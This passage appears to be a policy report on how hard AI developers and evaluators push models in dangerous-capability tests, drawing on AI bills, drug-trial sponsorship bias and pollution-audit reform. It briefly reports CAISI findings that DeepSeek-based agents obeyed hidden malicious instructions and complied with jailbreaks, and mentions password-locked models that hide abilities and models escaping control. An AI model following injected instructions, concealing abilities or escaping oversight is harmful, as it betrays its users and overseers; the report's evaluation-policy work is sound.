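If the law requires that the chance of the model being dangerous after a clean result be 5% or less, the developer needs a test that would catch the danger about 80% of the time, so it has a reason to pay for more elicitation. But if the regulator treats every clean result alike, the developer can also pass with a test that would catch the danger only 20% of the time, which is cheaper and less likely to find a problem. Putting the burden of proof on the developer therefore produces strong tests only if officials can recognise and reject weak ones.

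Drug law gives the FDA this power. A manufacturer must supply "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the agency can reject a trial that falls short or reanalyse the data itself. AI regulators would find this harder because nobody knows p for a real capability test. The best available substitutes are to check the effort that went into the test or to see whether the same testers can recover an ability that someone has deliberately hidden.

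American chemicals law shows what can happen when the government carries the burden of proof. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency needed some evidence that a chemical was risky or widely used before it could order a company to test it. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), a report by Congress's investigative arm, the Government Accountability Office, found that the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when it began its reviews. The agency spent about ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, one of the best-studied poisons, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in 1991. Congress rewrote the law in 2016.

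A regulator has far fewer frontier models to examine than chemicals, so the comparison isn't exact. But chemical companies had much the same incentive as AI developers have. A company that tested its own chemical thoroughly risked giving the government evidence against it. If an AI regulator has to prove danger, it will need its own testers, access to a version of the model without refusals and enough money to test it, because the developer gains nothing by helping.

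### Four federal proposals

Congress had not passed a frontier AI law by early December 2026, but three bills were under discussion, along with a draft from Anthropic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in who runs the tests and what a developer must do before releasing a model.

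The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before wide use, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. The bill's emergency power to stop a model puts the burden on the government instead, since it applies when a model poses a serious and immediate danger.

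Of the four proposals, SAFE gives the developer the least control over elicitation effort. It also gives officials the most reason to worry about what they find, because their own testers would be at fault if they missed a danger. Most of its provisions would take 18 months to start, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately. During those 18 months, the Secretary could stop a model but would not yet have the embedded testers who could supply the evidence for doing so.

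Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations would test the model instead of the government. Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). Because the burden is on the developer, the bill's effect depends heavily on whether the regulator may reject an evaluator's weak test. If the regulator may not, the developer gains by finding the least demanding evaluator.

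The FRONTIER Act has changed since its introduction on 23 July (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). Under the July version, described in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce would license the verification organisations. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. Those rules would be an obvious place to require a minimum level of elicitation. Representative Lori Trahan's December revision has no binding federal safety standards, according to Hashim and colleagues, although the government could still block a dangerous model. Without a standard for developers to meet, the government itself would mostly have to make the case against a model.

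Anthropic's draft, which Politico published on 16 October, puts the heaviest burden on the government. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court of a foreseeable and imminent risk, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The risk would have to be that a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

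To win such a case, the department would need very strong tests. But the evaluators could certify themselves, developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and the department could never set standards for their work. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who expects auditors to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours, but an evaluator who tested lightly would seldom find one.

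| Proposal | Who tests | Who carries the burden | Main effect of a weak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the company | Mostly the developer | A dangerous model may pass, and the government is responsible |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The developer, which needs approval | Approval comes more easily, unless the regulator rejects the test |
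| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Mostly the government | The government lacks evidence to block the model |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | The government, in court | The government almost certainly loses |

There is a reasonable case for involving a court, because a judge can stop an official from using a safety law to punish a company or help its rival. A US export-control directive had already led Anthropic to suspend two models in June, and Hashim sees the draft as the work of a company targeted by a capricious government. Under the draft, the court would consider the harm that a block would cause to the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the draft doesn't mention the harm from leaving the model in use. That omission is much harder to defend than the court's role,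 and one added sentence could correct it.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put the company's existing proposals into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. He promised to revise the wording on overriding state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks Cimino addressed details and missed what was wrong with the bill as a whole. His complaint seems fair on elicitation at least, because better wording on state laws would not make the tests stronger.

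### What developers must disclose now

Most binding AI rules in the United States currently come from state laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers the laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting. None of the three federal bills would override stronger state laws, but the July version of FRONTIER would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

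California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

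SB 53 sets no minimum for elicitation effort, and the summaries it requires need not include the number of attempts, the token budget, the tools or the time spent. A Californian developer can therefore comply by truthfully reporting that its tests found no dangerous ability, even if the tests lasted only an afternoon. The European code of practice, by contrast, addresses elicitation directly.

SB 53 also makes precise promises risky. Anthropic, endorsing the bill before it passed, noted that developers would face monetary penalties for failing to keep the commitments in their frameworks. This gives developers an incentive to be vague, because it is easier to show that a developer broke a promise to give each attempt 50 million tokens than a promise to do "appropriate" testing. The state could remove this incentive by requiring every developer to report the same few facts about its testing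 effort.

New York came closer to doing so. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the state's RAISE Act, then still a bill, would make developers publish their policies for assessing and reducing risk, as California's SB 53 would. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It required developers to describe their testing procedures in detail, including whether someone could make the model more dangerous by modifying it, giving it more computing power or combining it with other software. They also had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments that replaced much of the text with language modelled on SB 53, which has no comparable rule on repeating tests. The record-keeping rule would have helped readers judge a test without requiring the state to decide how much effort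 is enough.

The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. By June 2026 President Trump had signed an executive order calling for a voluntary scheme (Quartz, 2026). A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration already does, so these arrangements may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. But a developer can meet the deadline even if the audit is cursory.

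### The US centre's tests of Chinese models

The American government has a direct interest in the result when CAISI tests a Chinese model. President Trump's *AI Action Plan* (2025) directed CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and agreement with the Communist Party's positions. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (September 2025) used 19 benchmarks of ability, cost, security and censorship to compare three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

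The American models did better on every headline measure. On software and hacking tasks, the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance. In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, that model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results, he said they showed that relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

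Eric Hartford, who develops openly released models, argued in response in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that the report had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft in the models, and that the government was presenting ordinary weaknesses as a national threat to discourage people from using open models. A weakness to jailbreaks does show poor safeguards rather than hostile intent. But CAISI's measurements still matter to users, because an agent that obeys a stranger's hidden instructions is a problem for the company using it, whatever the developer intended.

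The US government benefits when American models look better than Chinese ones. In CAISI's report, that gives it a reason to elicit the Chinese models' skills lightly but attack them hard when testing for weaknesses. A scaffold that happens to suit American models would also lower DeepSeek's scores without anyone intending it. The jailbreak comparison depends on how people use the models, because a developer can add filters to a model it runs on its own servers, while downloaded weights come without them. The measured gap between DeepSeek and the American models is realistic for an attacker who downloads DeepSeek's weights, but it overstates the difference for a business that adds its own filters.

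CAISI's results may still be right. Other rankings at the time also put GPT-5 ahead of DeepSeek's models, and outsiders can download the DeepSeek models and repeat the skill tests with more effort. CAISI later evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking and rated it the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones. The ranking of the best models is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the size of each gap is more doubtful, at least until a tester with no stake in the result has tuned the prompts and scaffold separately for each model.

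### A British tester that can't block a release

When the British government set up UK AISI in 2023, it said the institute was not a regulator. Developers therefore decide whether to release a model after the institute has tested it. In 2024 Politico reported that most leading developers had not given the institute the pre-release access that the government had announced at its 2023 AI safety summit. Access has improved since, but it is still voluntary.

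The department that runs the institute also promotes British technology. In February 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. In July it signed one with OpenAI that covered both possible infrastructure investment and sharing technical information with the institute. A department that negotiates over investment and access together has a reason to avoid disputes about either.

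An institute that can't block a model's release gets access more easily, because developers risk less by letting it in. It can also report a problem more easily, because it doesn't have to defend a ban in court or explain to ministers why a popular product is unavailable. UK AISI, which has no power to block, could therefore publish evidence that token limits like those it usually set had hidden much of what models could do in hacking tests. A licensing agency that had approved models under those limits would have had to admit that its approvals rested on weak tests, and might have been slower to look for such evidence.

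The disadvantage is that a developer may ignore what the institute finds. A veto would fix that, but it would also give developers more reason to limit the institute's access to each model and its time for testing. Parliament would have to combine the veto with a legal right to that access and time, or the institute's tests could get worse as it gained power.

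## Learn from drug trials paid for by the manufacturer

Drug companies pay for most tests of their own products, much as AI developers do. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) cites an estimate that industry funds 70% of clinical trials. Medicine has thousands of trials to compare, and those that a manufacturer pays for favour its product more often than other trials do. This sponsorship effect can appear even when nobody has falsified data. Its causes are more useful to people who test AI than its exact size, because several of them have close counterparts in capability tests.

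### How much the sponsor matters

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh and colleagues, is the broadest review of the evidence. It pooled papers that each compared manufacturers' studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The 75 papers it included cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked well (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies favoured a product, a ratio of 1.27 would mean about 64% of the manufacturer's studies did. Cochrane graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

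The usual checks on a trial's quality would not have revealed the problem. Reviewers ask whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random, concealed the assignments in advance, kept track of the patients and reported all the outcomes. Cochrane found no difference between manufacturers' studies and others on these points. Manufacturers' studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

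These ratios don't prove that sponsorship changes results, because a company may sponsor better drugs or test them against weaker rivals. Oostrom found that companies do both. A fairer comparison is between trials of the same two drugs with different sponsors.

*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) covers 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia with one another. Of these, 30 were funded by a manufacturer and had an abstract that could be rated. The researchers masked the drugs' names and doses, and two doctors who did not know who had funded each trial judged which drug came out better. The sponsor's drug won in 27 of the 30. Lilly's trials tended to favour its own olanzapine over Janssen's risperidone, while Janssen's tended to favour risperidone. The two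 drugs can't each be better than the other, so the companies' skill at backing good drugs can't fully explain the results.

Oostrom made the same kind of comparison with 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, including some that no company had funded. The clearest example is paroxetine, an antidepressant. The table shows the share of patients who responded to treatment in trials that compared paroxetine with a placebo.

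| Was paroxetine's maker involved? | Paroxetine | Placebo | Advantage of paroxetine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| No | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The difference linked to sponsorship is 14 points (16 minus 2). Across all pairs of treatments, a drug's advantage was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its maker was involved, or 49% of the average advantage of 0.35. That share rose to 83% for pairs of drugs that only companies had tested, probably because the sponsors had opposing interests. Allowing for the time since approval reduced the effect only from 0.17 to 0.14. This adjustment matters because makers fund most of a drug's early trials, and a drug may win approval partly through lucky early results.

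### How an honest trial can favour its sponsor

A company can start by comparing its drug with something easy to beat. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show that a drug works but not that it is better than what doctors already prescribe.

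If the company compares its drug with a rival's, it also has to choose the rival's dose. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and each helps 30% of patients at a low dose and 50% at a full dose. Company A tests a full dose of its own drug against a low dose of Company B's, and finds that its own drug helps 50% of patients while B's helps 30%. Company B does the reverse and gets the same result in its own favour. Both companies could carry out their trials without error and report every number correctly.

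Heres and colleagues found dosing that could have worked this way. Several trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, although 20 mg was the most effective dose. Others allowed up to 12 mg of risperidone, although studies from the mid-1990s had put its best range at 4 to 8 mg and linked higher doses to more side effects with no added benefit. Janssen used 2 to 6 mg in its own trials. Doctors also have to raise the dose of risperidone in steps but can start olanzapine at full strength, which gives olanzapine an early advantage in a short trial. Heres and colleagues stress that they could not prove any of this changed a result, and that most of the problems were subtle and did not look like attempts to deceive.

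Trials of statins, which lower cholesterol, provide better evidence that the choice of dose can decide a result. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues, 2007) examined 192 trials that compared a statin with another drug. Among the 95 that disclosed industry funding, the odds of a result favouring the drug under test were about 20 times as high when its maker had funded the trial. The confidence interval was wide, from 4 to 93, but even a fourfold increase is large. As one possible explanation, Bero and colleagues cited a review of 42 trials comparing statins, almost all of which used doses that were not equivalent.

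Naci, Dias and Ades (2014), in *Industry sponsorship bias in research findings*, then compared 183 statin trials dose by dose. They found no systematic difference between industry-sponsored trials and the rest. The change in cholesterol differed by an average of 1.77 mg/dL between the two groups, with an interval from about 11 in one direction to 8 in the other. They concluded that real differences between the drugs at particular doses explained the earlier findings. Some bias may remain, because the two studies covered different sets of trials and only 37 of the 183 trials in this one had no industry sponsor. Still, companies most likely measured cholesterol accurately and gained their advantage by choosing what to compare.

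Dose seems to explain less of the effect in psychiatry. Oostrom found that a drug's dose did not differ significantly between trials with and without its maker's involvement, and the effect remained when only equal doses were compared. But that comparison matched trials on minimum dose, so it would miss a low upper limit such as the 15 mg cap on olanzapine. All the recorded features of the trials and patients together accounted for about 4% of the effect, though the interval ran from −38% to 45%.

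Sponsors can also gain from the choice of outcome. Heres and colleagues question trials that measure weight gain when doctors already know that the sponsor's drug causes little and its rival causes a lot. Researchers who measure many outcomes can also wait for the results and then emphasize one that favours the drug. Suppose they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of looking significantly better by luck. The chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%.

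Finally, a company can leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials and found that good results made publication noticeably more likely for sponsored drugs but hardly more likely for others. To estimate how many trials were missing, Oostrom looked up 163 antidepressant trials that researchers had registered between 2006 and 2010. Only 23% had results in the data, which suggests about four trials for every visible one. The share of the sponsorship effect that publication explains depends on how one fills the gap:

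| Assumption about the missing trials | Share of the effect explained |
|---|---|
| The 77 known unpublished trials are the only ones | 20% |
| Each known unpublished trial stands for four | About 50% |
| Every trial in the data, published or not, stands for four | About 90% |

The last estimate counts each known unpublished trial 19 times, so it depends heavily on whether those 77 trials resemble the ones nobody can see. Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect. Publication bias clearly matters, but the estimates of its share range from 20% to 90%, so other causes could also account for much of the effect.

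### Dose and elicitation effort

Of these choices, the dose of the comparison drug is the most like elicitation effort. A larger token budget can help a model succeed more often, just as a higher dose can help a drug work for more patients. Every trial needs a dose and every capability test needs some level of effort, so even an honest tester has to choose. There may also be a good reason to choose a low setting. A doctor might keep a dose down to limit side effects, and UK AISI limited tokens so that it could compare models. The result is then true for the setting used, and it misleads only readers who take it as true of the drug or model in general.

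The other choices have counterparts too, which the table sets out for a developer that would prefer a low score on a danger test.

| Choice in a drug trial | How it helps the sponsor | Counterpart in a danger test |
|---|---|---|
| Give the rival drug a low dose | The rival looks weaker than it is | Set a small token budget or use a simple scaffold |
| Raise the rival's dose slowly in a short trial | The trial ends before the rival takes full effect | Set a deadline that leaves little time to improve the scaffold |
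| Pick the best outcome afterwards | Luck looks like a benefit | Report single attempts after seeing a worrying score over several |
| Leave a bad trial unpublished | Readers see mostly successes | Leave out the runs in which the model did best |

A trial without a biased sponsor can still use doses that favour one drug. In CATIE, a large, publicly funded antipsychotic trial, olanzapine did relatively well, and some critics attributed this to its dose. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* reports that patients took an average of 20.1 mg of olanzapine a day, which doctors generally consider equivalent to 160 mg of ziprasidone. Patients on ziprasidone averaged only 112.8 mg. An outside evaluator can likewise choose a scaffold that unintentionally favours one model over another.

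### What trial registration changed

Researchers register a trial by publicly recording its plan, including the main outcome they will use to judge the treatment. Since 2005, many leading medical journals have refused to publish trials that were not registered before patients enrolled. Registration makes it harder to switch outcomes after seeing the data and lets outsiders count the trials that are never published.

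*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. All 25 trials published from 2000 onwards had been registered before publication, but none of the 30 earlier ones had.

| Result on the main outcome | Published before 2000 | Published from 2000 |
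|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 (40%) | 22 (88%) |
| Significant harm | 1 (3%) | 1 (4%) |

Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If the researchers had been able to present one of those as the main result, the later trials might have looked nearly as successful as the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out tougher comparison treatments as the cause of the fall, because the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones. They ruled out a lack of company support too, because 23 of the 25 had some industry money or free medicines.

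The comparison still can't show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. The sample is small, and other things changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care improved, so new treatments had less room to improve outcomes further, and the institute became more involved in designing and running trials. Eighteen of the 25 later trials also received their first funding before 2000, so many were probably planned before they were registered. Registration could have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end, but it is unlikely to have shaped the original designs.

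The 8% success rate may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a more recent analysis of 120 very large trials, found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Because a public institute funded all of the heart trials, they provide little evidence of how registration affects a company with a product to sell.

Oostrom has more direct evidence on that question. The sponsorship effect was about 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones, and it was close to zero in registered trials. But only 12% of the trials in the sample had been registered, and a 2007 US law required researchers to report results, so the fall may have had several causes. Registration has not solved the problem of missing results, since only about a quarter of registered trials report any.

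Registration does even less to prevent a company from choosing an unfair dose. A company can register a trial that gives patients too little of a rival's drug, follow the plan exactly and publish everything. Likewise, a developer could announce in advance that it will test a model with 2 million tokens per attempt, do so, and still miss a dangerous ability that appears only with more tokens.

### Where capability tests differ from drug trials

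A drug company wants its product to show a large benefit, whereas an AI developer usually wants a low score on a danger test. Most of the evidence from drug trials therefore applies to tests of useful skills, especially to tables in which a developer compares its new model with its rivals'.

A danger test is more like a trial that looks for side effects, because the company hopes to find little in either. The evidence on such trials is thin. Cochrane found only four papers on whether manufacturers' studies report more favourable results about harm. The pooled ratio was 1.37, but the interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so manufacturers' studies might be less likely to report favourable results, or almost three times as likely. Heres and colleagues give examples of selective reporting, such as papers that left out information on weight gain, a very likely side effect of olanzapine. These examples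 show that selective reporting can happen, but AI testers can't use them to estimate how often.

The difference in direction also means that careless work can hurt a drug company but help an AI developer. A small or sloppy trial tends to hide a drug's benefit, so a company that wants to show a benefit has reason to run a large, careful trial. Heres and colleagues observe that companies' trials often had better methods than independent ones, some of which had as few as nine patients in a group. Careless elicitation lowers a model's score, which may be what a developer wants from a danger test. The drug figures may therefore understate the problem for danger tests.

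In a non-inferiority trial, the drug company's position is closer to the AI developer's. The company tries to show that its drug is not much worse than another, so it hopes to find no important difference. The result depends on how large a difference counts as important. Heres and colleagues criticise trials that would have declared two drugs equivalent if the sponsor's drug achieved just over 60% of the other's effect. A developer faces a similar choice when it argues that a new model adds little danger beyond existing ones, and readers need to know how large an increase in danger it would have accepted.

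Doctors also have dosing guidelines. Heres and colleagues could check the doses in the antipsychotic trials against one that gave 2 to 8 mg a day for risperidone and 10 to 30 mg for olanzapine. AI testers have no comparable guideline for tokens, attempts or scaffolds, and one would quickly go out of date. A drug also stays the same for decades, so rival companies and universities can test it repeatedly. Developers often replace a model within months, before anyone has built up comparable tests under different sponsors.

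Most AI tests also aren't part of a legal approval process like the FDA's. The FDA recommends three to five controlled trials for approval of a new antidepressant. This difference only partly weakens the analogy, because 86% of the treatment groups in Oostrom's data come from trials published after the FDA had approved the drug, which companies often used for marketing. The effect of sponsorship was still about 0.15 standard deviations when Oostrom excluded trials published before approval, so it doesn't depend on a company's need to win approval.

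### What AI testers can use

The drug evidence is useful for deciding what to check, but the 49% and the 1.27 shouldn't be used to correct an AI score. They describe how often, or by how much, medical studies favour a product, and they come from a field with different incentives and far more data.

Reviewers should check how hard the developer pushed the model, because a study can do well on general measures of quality and still favour its sponsor. A system card may describe careful scoring, a large set of tasks and an outside reviewer without showing whether the model had enough tokens or a decent scaffold. Reviewers should also ask for a list of every run, including abandoned ones, since Oostrom's results suggest that missing trials can matter more than badly designed ones.

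Heres and colleagues sensibly suggest asking the maker of the rival drug to propose its dose and schedule, because that company knows the drug best and wants it to do well. In the same way, a developer comparing models on useful skills could ask its competitors for the prompts and settings that suit their models. In a danger test, the developer knows the model best but may prefer a low score, so it should supply technical help while someone who gains from finding the danger decides how hard to push.

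Registration is also worth copying if the plan covers effort as well as outcomes and someone outside the company checks whether the planned effort is enough. Heres and colleagues proposed a similar check for drugs, in which regulators could review a trial's plan beforehand and correct obvious flaws. An outsider who spots a 15 mg cap at that stage can have it raised, but correcting it after the trial means running the trial again.

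## Choose and pay the evaluator

An outsider who checks a developer's tests needs a reason to push for more effort, and that depends a good deal on who hires and pays them. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where false reports fell by about 80% after a reform stopped factories from choosing and paying their own auditors and had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. AI evaluators don't yet work under comparable rules. When the evaluator Transluce worked inside OpenAI in late 2026, it took no fee, but OpenAI approved Transluce's staff and decided what they could see.

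### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat began to require yearly audits of factories with a high risk of pollution. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could ban an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

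Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the board. They took 473 plants in two industrial regions and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which lasted two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
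- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

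Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old rules. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne dust and soot, the auditors reported 93% of plants within the limit, while the colleges found 41%. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' dust readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges', apparently because auditors who made up a number chose one that would pass without attracting attention.

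Under the new rules, false passes were about 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more violations at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

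Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with most of the reduction in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. A few plants under the old rules had extreme readings, and capping these reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The board mostly saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's power, for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little reason to clean up even when the auditor told the truth. Better AI evaluators will likewise give developers little reason to change if nobody acts on the findings.

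### Which part of the reform worked

Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks all started together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one would have done much alone. If a central fund had paid the auditors but plants had still chosen them, plants could have picked lenient ones. If auditors had earned more but nobody had checked their work, they could have kept the extra money and still made up readings.

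The bonuses came a year later, which gives some indication of their separate effect. Pollution readings reported under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, after allowing for trends, with no such jump under the old rules. This is weaker evidence than the randomised comparison, because something else could have changed at the same time. The bonuses also look too small to explain honest work by themselves. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, but the most accurate auditors earned only 17,500 more than the least accurate. At those average costs, an auditor who cared only about that year's profit would still have cheated, so fear of losing future work probably mattered too.

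The old rules required qualifications, limited repeat business and carried the threat of a ban, but false reports were still common. Accreditation, a popular idea in AI policy, may therefore not be enough to make evaluators' reports reliable. The European Commission's AI Office has presented a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, the Federation of American Scientists proposes a body that would accredit and fund evaluators. Judging by the Gujarat evidence, the funding would probably do more good than the accreditation, provided that the developer didn't choose the evaluator.

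Repeat checks are harder to apply to AI testing. A college could measure a chimney's emissions and get close to the right answer. A second team of AI testers can prove that the first team missed an ability, but if the second team also finds nothing, both may have missed it. A bonus for agreement could then reward both teams for making too little effort.

One way round this is to give the evaluator a test with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the payer secretly changes the thing under inspection and checks whether the inspector reports the change. The password-locked models that researchers use to study elicitation would serve this purpose. A fund could include one among each evaluator's assignments and pay more to evaluators who recover the hidden ability.

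The penalty for missing something also has to be large if checks are rare. Suppose an evaluator can save $200,000 by cutting short its tests of a model that has a dangerous ability. A second team repeats one evaluation in five and finds the missed ability half the time. The chance of exposure is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so the penalty must exceed $2 million to make the shortcut unprofitable. If the second team repeated every evaluation, a penalty of just over $400,000 would be enough. These figures are invented, and the true penalty would have to be higher because an evaluator doesn't know beforehand whether there is anything to miss. Leading developers release few enough models that repeating every major evaluation is realistic.

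### Credit ratings and company accounts

A company that issues bonds usually pays the agency that rates them. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. AI evaluators have a lot of business at stake with each client, because there are so few leading developers. An evaluator with four equally large clients would lose a quarter of its income if it offended one of them and that client left.

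Reporting lines within an organisation may matter too. Griffin and Tang, also cited by Duflo and colleagues, studied how two teams at one rating agency assessed collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by bundles of loans. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. A developer could apply this finding without hiring anybody by making sure that the staff who run its danger tests don't report to the person responsible for the launch.

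In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies that required issuers to pay up front. A developer that pays an evaluator up front likewise can't withhold the fee after a bad result, but it can still take its next model to another evaluator.

Company auditing had its own crisis in 2001, when the American energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 still let companies pay for their own audits but made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. It barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. If someone who worked on a company's audit becomes its finance chief, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for a year. The act also created an oversight board that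 inspects auditors and can fine them. Three former heads of the US markets regulator wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not.

*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) provides some evidence that the inspections helped. Many foreign companies sell shares in the United States, but some countries did not let the American board inspect their auditors. Auditors whom the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. Countries that let the inspectors in may differ in other ways, so this is less convincing than a randomised experiment. But the results suggest that checking an auditor's work can help even when the client still pays, which is useful if developers insist on paying their evaluators.

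### Five arrangements for an AI test

The table compares the main options for a dangerous-capability test.

| Arrangement | Effect on elicitation effort | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The developer picks and pays the evaluator | Lowers it, because the evaluator wants the next contract | Little money, but readers have less reason to trust the result |
| The developer gives access but no money | Lowers it somewhat, because the evaluator wants the next invitation and may be short of staff | Donations, which may run out |
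| A pooled fund pays and assigns the evaluator | Roughly neutral, and raises it if the fund rewards evaluators who find what others miss | A levy, an administrator, and time for the evaluator to learn the developer's systems |
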